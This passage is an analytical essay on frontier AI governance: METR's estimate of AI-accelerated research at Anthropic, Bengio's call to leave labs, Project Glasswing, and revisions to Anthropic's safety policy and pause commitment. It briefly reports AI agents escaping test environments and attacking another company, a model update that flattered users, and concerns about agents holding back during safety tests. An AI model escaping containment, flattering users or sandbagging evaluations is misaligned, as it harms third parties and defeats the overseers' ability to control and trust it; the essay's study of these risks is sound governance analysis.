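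But researchers can have access to frontier models without working for the company that sells them. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Somebody has to build the models that outsiders study, but as long as several companies are doing so, it need not be the most careful one. However, outsiders need the developer's consent, which a less careful developer may refuse.

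Safety research can also make AI easier to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field often debated whether this counted as safety research, given its economic value, and said that it did. The technique makes models more helpful and less harmful, but it also helped turn them into products whose revenue pays for larger models. A careful firm therefore cannot always get the safety benefit without also speeding up AI development.

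The argument's least controversial premise is that careful developers need revenue. Earlier in 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Todd also explained that revenue buys computing power, which keeps growth going. No charity could replace customers in funding commitments for computing power as large as Anthropic's.

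Revenue makes AI safer only if enough of it reaches safety work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, but the check would have tested the argument's assumption that selling AI supports safety work.

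### Influence on rivals and lawmakers

In a race to the top, a leading company adopts a safeguard, customers and staff come to expect it, and rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. In *Two Anthropics*, an essay on Anthropic's business, Dubach objected that the resemblance does not prove Anthropic's influence, because large developers under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar policies anyway. Dubach also argued that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for revenue and contracts.

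Dubach called the theory harder to falsify than it looks, but it would be stronger evidence than resemblance if a rival accepted a burden it had previously declined, soon after Anthropic accepted it and without a law or a large customer demanding it. Altman's matching promise in September to give evaluators access came close, but promising access is easier than providing it, and OpenAI had its own reasons to invite scrutiny after the July incident.

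Competition can also lead a careful firm to weaken its safety commitments. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company dropped its pause commitment because unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If competition works this way, the least careful serious competitor influences the common standard at least as much as the most careful one does.

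A law could achieve more than imitation because it also binds firms that would never voluntarily copy a rival. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap includes advocating a way for policymakers to manage AI risk across the industry worldwide. Lawmakers are more likely to listen to a company with frontier models and large revenue than to a university laboratory. But they are equally likely to listen to a frontier company that wants weak rules, so this influence is a reason to build frontier models only if the careful firm uses it differently from its competitors.

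### What gradual release reveals

Gradual release does sometimes work as OpenAI describes. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their bad decisions. OpenAI's tests before release had not stopped the update, but users noticed the problem almost at once, and the company withdrew the update within days. More time in the laboratory might not have revealed the fault, because it emerged in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people.

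The July attack fits the theory less well. The agents escaped from a test environment, so OpenAI's own testing exposed another company to harm. Gradual release assumes that danger begins when customers receive a model and that early failures will be small. Neither is guaranteed once developers use capable agents inside their own companies.

The public also learns less from released models than the argument for iterative deployment implies, because companies keep more powerful ones for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Even Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by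 a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below what METR later found.

A company that releases models in stages must also be able to withdraw a release. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did the same in January 2025. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. Publishing them lets many more researchers look for faults, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after other people have copied its weights.

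### How much speed a careful firm adds

The best public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

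The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR found other evidence more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central point.

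Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling implies for the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let *c* be the growth rate of computing power, *e* the old growth rate of efficiency, and *x* the factor by which *e* must rise for overall progress to double while *c* stays the same:

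*c* + *xe* = 2(*c* + *e*), so *x* = 2 + *c*/*e*

If computing power had contributed between half as much as efficiency and an equal amount, efficiency would have to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the range Cotra gives. Improving efficiency takes computing power to test ideas as well as researchers' labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the increase in efficiency growth. Cotra widened her range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty, which implies four to nine times as much labor. Because new ideas also become harder to find, she settled on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve.

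Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled progress in this way. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. An earlier judgment by the company may have been too relaxed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

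ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the doubling with Amodei's appeal to slow down. Nearly all of the measured acceleration came before the appeal, which weakens the contrast. METR's data cover roughly the year to October 2026, and Amodei published his appeal on 12 September. Anthropic's rate of progress over the following year would be a fairer test.

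METR's estimate also concerns how fast Anthropic's own models improve, whereas the argument for building depends on how much sooner the whole industry reaches dangerous capabilities because Anthropic exists. Anthropic adds little speed if rivals would have automated their research just as quickly without it, but it could add a great deal if they are hurrying to keep up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. That may mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

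Some critics say Anthropic once promised not to advance the frontier at all. People in the AI safety community recall private assurances to this effect, including to early investors, and employees have disputed that the company broke such a promise. Anthropic's published statements are more modest. In 2023 it said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun to deploy it only once its lead over publicly available models had narrowed.

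Those statements describe what Anthropic wanted and did, and they don't bind it in later years. But someone who joined or funded the company because of them could reasonably have expected it to avoid speeding up the race. Whether or not Anthropic broke a promise, it has since doubled its own rate of progress and needs a new argument for why that speed is acceptable.

### Which premise decides the result

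This example uses invented numbers to show how the premises fit together. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 15 percent if a certain careful firm did not exist. The firm lowers that chance by 2 percentage points through better safeguards on its own models and on the models of rivals that copy it. But by competing, it also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and each month of lost preparation adds a quarter of a percentage point.

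| Months of preparation lost | Risk removed by safeguards | Risk added by speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 points | 1 point | 14% |
| 8 | 2 points | 2 points | 15% |
| 12 | 2 points | 3 points | 16% |

If the firm's safeguards lower the risk by 2 percentage points, the firm makes the world safer if it shortens the time to prepare by less than eight months, and more dangerous otherwise. The claim that AI is coming anyway matters because it affects how much preparation time is lost. If rivals would have reached the same capabilities on the same date, no time is lost and the risk falls to 13 percent.

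The premises about research, revenue and influence affect the size of the firm's benefit. Suppose half of that benefit comes from rivals copying its safeguards. If rivals don't copy them, the safeguards remove only 1 point, and the firm breaks even at four months of acceleration instead of eight. Someone who believes in the race to the top can therefore accept twice as much acceleration as a skeptic.

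Amodei's case for pacing assumes that a month of preparation is worth far more now than it was in 2023. Suppose that losing a month in those early years added only 0.05 points to the risk. A firm that shortened preparation by twelve months back then would have added 0.6 points, well below the 2 points its safeguards removed. If it shortened preparation by another twelve months today, when each month is worth 0.25 points, it would add 3 points. On Amodei's view, Anthropic could therefore have been right to join the race and still be wrong to keep developing AI at full speed. METR's estimate concerns the period when he thinks time is most valuable.

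His view probably understates how useful extra time would have been early on. Researchers may have needed capable models before they could use a pause well, but legislatures could have spent an extra year in 2023 writing laws, training inspectors and negotiating with other governments. Amodei himself now includes time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

### The case for leaving

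Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks that careful people should stop taking part in the AI companies' race. On 8 October 2026 he published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to researchers who had trained with him or learned from his work. He acknowledged that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to go on doing the work he loved, and that he changed course only after ChatGPT appeared.

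Bengio conceded that people inside the companies have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claims that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China and that each company must beat the others because only it will use the result morally. In his view, it matters little who gets there first, because neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build such AI safely.

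A week earlier Bengio had briefed the United Nations Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave speeches much like his. He thought they did not act like leaders who believed they had a choice. He recalled the American offer of 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison also helps his opponents, because if two governments with a specific plan before them could not stop an arms race, one company's withdrawal may not stop the AI race.

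His letter is advice to individuals, and the effect of following it depends on who leaves. In the middle row of the table above, the firm adds 2 points of risk and its safeguards remove 2, so the total stays at 15 percent. Suppose half of its safety researchers resign and the rest of the company keeps working almost as fast. If the safeguards then remove only 1 point and the added risk falls only to 1.75 points, the total rises to 15.75 percent. The resignations make the world safer only if the researchers remove more than 0.75 points by working elsewhere or by making the public listen. The case for Bengio's advice is much stronger for engineers who make models more capable, because the firm loses speed instead of safeguards when they leave.

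Bengio offers an alternative place to work, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design and does not scheme against people. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the month of his letter, and he said he had a plan to secure billions more. He therefore has an interest in recruiting, though not in profit. LawZero also directly tests Anthropic's claim that safety research on the most capable systems needs a commercial frontier company, because it has no shareholders and does not need to sell its AI. If it produces safety methods that work on those systems, the claim will look much weaker. Anthropic currently has around six hundred times as much money as the two governments have committed to LawZero.

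### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had a chance to show the benefits of its strategy in April 2026. It had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers have not yet discovered or patched. The model could reportedly do this in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it widely. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, the company instead started Project Glasswing, which gave a handful of critical infrastructure providers access to the model and committed $100 million to helping them strengthen their systems before attackers obtained similar tools.

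This is close to what a defender of careful building would hope for. Working at the frontier let Anthropic find out what such a model could do, and its revenue and investors let it afford the program. It gave up broad sales of a model that many customers would have wanted. A less careful company might have sold the same model to everyone at once.

The protection was incomplete, however. Within weeks, reports emerged that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. Finding flaws also proved much easier than fixing them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. According to the ledger, about 4 percent of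 the total had been fixed.

Anthropic is not entirely to blame for the low share. Maintainers have to confirm each flaw and write a patch that does not break anything else, and some repairs may be missing from the ledger. But Glasswing's value depended on defenders using the head start that Anthropic's restraint gave them, and they could only partly use it. The head start was also short, because OpenAI had released its own model rated critical for cybersecurity by the end of September, less than six months after Anthropic held Mythos back.

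Just Security considered Anthropic's choices in the project reasonable but objected that the company had made them alone. No regulator or government could have stopped it from releasing the model generally. Another company with a model of the same abilities might decide to sell it quickly. The article proposed that regulators should be able to test a model before its release and block it if the risk is unacceptable, much as banking supervisors use stress tests.

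Anthropic's choice of partners mattered as much as its decision to withhold the model. The organizations it chose could start repairing their systems first, while a hospital or small bank outside the program had to wait for someone else's patches. Giving priority to critical infrastructure was sensible because many people depend on it, but the hospital had no say in the order and no one to appeal to.

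### From building AI to writing its rules

If the first row of the table is correct and Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe by a point, the company has a good reason to keep building, but not to write the rules for other developers. Similarly, a hospital with the best surgeons should operate but has no special claim to draft malpractice law. The case for building rests on a comparison between Anthropic and whoever would take its place at the frontier. The alternative to Anthropic writing the rules is a legislature or a public agency, and being more careful than OpenAI is no evidence that Anthropic is better suited to the task than either.

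A defender could add that Anthropic knows things that lawmakers need and cannot learn elsewhere. The redactions in METR's report show that this is partly true. But it supports a duty to testify and open its records to officials more than a right to draft the law. To justify that right, the defender would also have to show that the rules Anthropic prefers serve people who don't own its shares. Even then, the company would lack legitimacy, because the people exposed to its calculated bet never agreed to it.

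The argument for building also makes it harder to trust a company's advice on rules. Suppose a legislature proposes to limit the computing power any one developer may use, and Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier as a result. An executive who sincerely believes that safety depends on Anthropic staying there will conclude that the limit makes the world more dangerous, and will lobby against it with the same arguments as an executive who cares only about profit.

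## Internal safety frameworks as promises

An internal safety framework is supposed to let outsiders check what a developer means when it claims to build AI carefully, because anyone can later compare the company's conduct with the text. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reports that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the same idea.

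### How a framework works

A framework begins by identifying a threat, such as somebody using an AI model to make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, which is one of the threats in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model reaches the capability threshold for this threat if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff test whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must have safeguards that include classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights.

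Anthropic has three more thresholds. One covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems with enough access and independence inside an important organization to sabotage it and make a later catastrophe more likely. The last, automated research and development, covers AI that does so much of AI research that every other danger could arrive very quickly.

Anthropic can reach the research threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and the trend likely to bring further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the methods each grow threefold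 in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

Company experts draft a risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose similar risks anyway. The two also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company can veto any of these decisions.

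OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, has the same basic parts. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model rated "high" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a model rated "critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its tests are meant to show when a model is approaching one of these levels, so that the company can plan its response in advance.

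Which threats a framework covers can matter as much as its safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still left cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understood the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought the company had to deal with the danger in practice. OpenAI's summer slowdown happened partly because Astra may have been approaching a cybersecurity threshold, and Anthropic has no equivalent threshold.

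### The pause commitment and its exceptions

For more than two years, the most important part of Anthropic's policy was its pause commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned what more capable models could do.

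The commitment always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through the versions. In 2023, a footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. In October 2024, the company widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the American government to regulate.

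The wider exception changed the commitment greatly, because an emergency of the kind described in 2023 might never happen, whereas one careless competitor near the frontier would meet the 2024 condition. For the sixteen months before Anthropic removed the pause commitment, the company therefore promised to pause only if its rivals were also careful, though few people outside the company seem to have read it that way.

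Anthropic also adjusted smaller requirements. According to its online revision log (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests finished three days after the three-month limit. In October 2024, the company extended the limit to six months, explaining that short intervals produced rushed tests. In May 2025, the same month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users rather than from theft by the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but outsiders can't rely much on a requirement that the company can narrow just as it takes effect.

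### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop most theft attempts by foreign governments, for example, became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but it kept the safeguards it already had.

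Anthropic added two kinds of document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals rather than hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some unreleased ones, and explain why it considers that danger justified.

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in August and covers February to July in 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the case on misalignment as numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways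 the argument could fail. A reader who disagrees can therefore say which step is wrong. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did this with the first report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was clearly low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company that is unsure whether it has crossed its own threshold cannot easily persuade governments that it is time to act.

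Anthropic's second reason was that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress in federal politics. The company had hoped that the world would see the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds. Its third reason was that some of the safeguards it had imagined might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

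Of these reasons, only the claim that no firm can build the safeguards alone directly explains why Anthropic could not keep the commitment, because a pause that waits for an impossible safeguard never ends. If a threshold is ambiguous, a company could set a clearer one or treat doubt as a reason to stop, as Anthropic says it did when it activated level 3. If governments are slow, a voluntary pause becomes more valuable as well as more expensive.

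Williams and Freund reported another argument for the change. If crossing a threshold means an expensive pause, the company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. Anthropic seems to have faced this pressure in February 2026. Its old policy required a detailed safety case once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In its log for 10 February, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that point, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced this threshold with a higher one and no longer promised the safety case, although it had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

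### Whether Anthropic had presented the promise as binding

Critics charged that people at Anthropic had let the public think the pause commitment was firmer than it was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, partly accepted this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always said so, but admitted that readers could easily have thought otherwise.

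Both statements are accurate, and the second is more damaging. A reader could find the exception in the footnotes. But Anthropic's summary called the policy a public commitment, and the company benefited from that reputation with recruits, officials and worried members of the public. Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. They noted that some people had lost trust in its newer commitments as a result.

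Their overall view was mixed, and they presented it as their own rather than GovAI's. They first disliked the rewrite, mainly because removing the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A Risk Report that admits such risks and defends the release anyway would alarm people less than a pause. They became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They thought the Roadmap and the Risk Reports were valuable but left the company "grading its own homework".

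They also argued that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have put Anthropic far behind a competitor. The collective action problem explains why the company would not promise to stop alone, but not why it left out promises like these.

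They also worried about imitation. Many companies had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and could now cite its example to weaken their own without adding any new reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described imitation working in the other direction. He wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and that rivals then become much more interested in that practice. This pressure cannot protect a pause commitment that recruits did not notice or believe.

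### Pausing as a two-firm game

Anthropic's main defense of the rewrite is that it faces a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In the simplest version, two firms each choose whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each firm, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
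|---|---|---|
| **Firm pauses** | Firm 3, rival 3 | Firm 0, rival 4 |
| **Firm races** | Firm 4, rival 0 | Firm 1, rival 1 |

If the rival pauses, the firm gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If the rival races, the firm gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for the firm either way, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

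Now suppose the firm promises to pause whatever happens. When the time comes, it would gain one point by breaking the promise, so a rival that understands the game has little reason to believe it. Being believed would not help the firm much, because a rival that expects it to pause can race and get 4 instead of 3. The firm's reputation could make the promise believable if the firm would lose more than one point in trust by breaking it. But the rival would still race, leaving the firm with nothing.

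A conditional promise, in which each firm agrees to pause for as long as the other does, works better. If each can see what the other is doing and respond at once, a firm that starts racing gets 1 instead of 3 because its rival races too, so both do better by pausing.

In practice, each firm would need evaluators to detect cheating. Let *p* be the probability that they catch a firm that secretly races before it gets ahead. If they catch it, both firms race and get 1 each. If they don't, the cheat gets 4. On average, cheating is worth:

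*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

When *p* is above one third, this is less than the 3 points from pausing, so on these numbers even fairly weak inspection would deter cheating. Better inspection also makes it safer for an honest firm to offer a conditional pause first, since its rival might cheat anyway. If the rival does cheat, the honest firm gets 1 if evaluators catch the rival and 0 if they don't, for an average of *p*. It would have got 1 by racing from the start, so it loses half a point on average when *p* is one half and nothing when inspection is perfect.

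More competitors make a joint pause harder. If five rivals each had an independent 90 percent chance of complying, there would be only a 59 percent chance that all five complied.

The table's most disputed assumption is the 0 for pausing alone. Because the payoffs include each firm's own fear of catastrophe, that 0 means a lone pause does almost nothing to make the world safer. Anthropic takes this view, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have been a credible sign of danger that pushed others to act. If they are right, a worried firm might value pausing alone at 2 rather than 0. It would then prefer to pause even while its rival raced, since racing too would give it only 1.

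Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if the company has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

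In the game, a conditional promise works because each firm can check the other. The second promise reads much like a conditional pause, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgment of its rivals, and no outside body decides when the condition is met. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to decide.

The rewrite also changed what Anthropic does when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the 2024 exception, it had to keep its strong safeguards unless it could show that a rival was careless. Since February, it adopts stronger safeguards only once it can show that its rivals are careful or far behind. With perfect information, the two rules would often lead to the same decision, but developers usually know little about each other's unreleased models. Under that uncertainty, the old rule favored pausing and the new one favors continuing.

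### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

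This resembles the conditional promise in the game, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards as long as its rivals keep theirs. A public release is also easier to check than whether a rival is about to pass a threshold, which was Anthropic's condition in 2024. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far standards can fall. If every developer followed the same rule, none could weaken its safeguards first, because each would have to remain more careful than the others. But a developer that didn't follow the rule could weaken its safeguards, and OpenAI could then lower its own to just above that level. OpenAI's leadership would also be judging whether the change added much risk while a competitor's product was taking its customers.

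Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, a year before Anthropic's rewrite. It described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. None of the three leading frameworks now contains an unconditional promise to stop. Google DeepMind drew less criticism than Anthropic, probably because it had never been known for promising to pause.

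OpenAI tightened other parts of its process in 2026. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a threshold system depends on whether tests have found a dangerous ability. For example, the developer might claim that an agent cannot leave its test environment, cite the lack of an internet connection and a record of failed escape attempts, and explain why the agent was not holding back during the tests. If the evidence is missing, the argument fails, even if no test has found a problem.

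The staged reviews address a weakness that became clear over the summer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test environment, and the September escape involved an internal research model. In both cases, a company that checks its models carefully only before release would have checked too late. Safety cases are weak in a different way, because the people who write them want the model to pass. A safety case protects the public only if a reviewer can reject its argument and stop the work, and under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

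Anthropic had promised a detailed case for safety at its lower research threshold, but in February it turned that promise into a recommendation for the industry. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction later in the year, making safety cases part of its own process after two serious containment failures.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Its changelog gives a short account of each revision.

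| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Defined the research threshold more clearly; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changed when Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports |
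| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold; restricted who sees complete Risk Reports; required public notice of redactions |

The April change to the research threshold matters a great deal. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether AI had to double the overall rate of progress or only the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant overall progress. That threshold is much harder to meet, and Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much research labor.

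In July, Anthropic excluded another case from the threshold, in which AI does a great deal of the research but progress from other sources slows, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic excluded it because the trend might then simply continue instead of accelerating. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But it also means that if progress did not speed up, people could lose much of their control over the research without Anthropic reaching the threshold.

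The May revision raised the weapons threshold in one respect and lowered it in another. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team of experts make a weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. A model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which is harder, but the weapon need only be as destructive as Covid-19.

Oversight also became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The trust gained real powers in April, though Mowshowitz noted that it had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly redacted version. The company said that as it grew, some of the material had become too sensitive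 to share so widely. Anthropic still relies on employees to object when the public version leaves out something important, but fewer of them can now notice such omissions.

None of the four revisions restored the pause commitment. Version 3.1 came closest by stating that Anthropic remained free to pause, but a company always has that freedom, and a commitment would limit its freedom not to pause.

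### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The new policy's first serious test was Anthropic's November announcement about the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the announcement through three versions of the company's share-offering document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

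The day before, Anthropic had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report covered only that model. For the announcement, Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in its policy. This was reasonable because an acceleration appears in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will act too late.

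An expectation is harder for outsiders to check, however. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Even the measured acceleration was close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July. No available method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2, which supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous thresholds.

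Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to pause or slow down when it met the threshold. The company had instead planned several measures for this point:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-funded attackers
- complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and for suspicious behavior by people or by other AI systems
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
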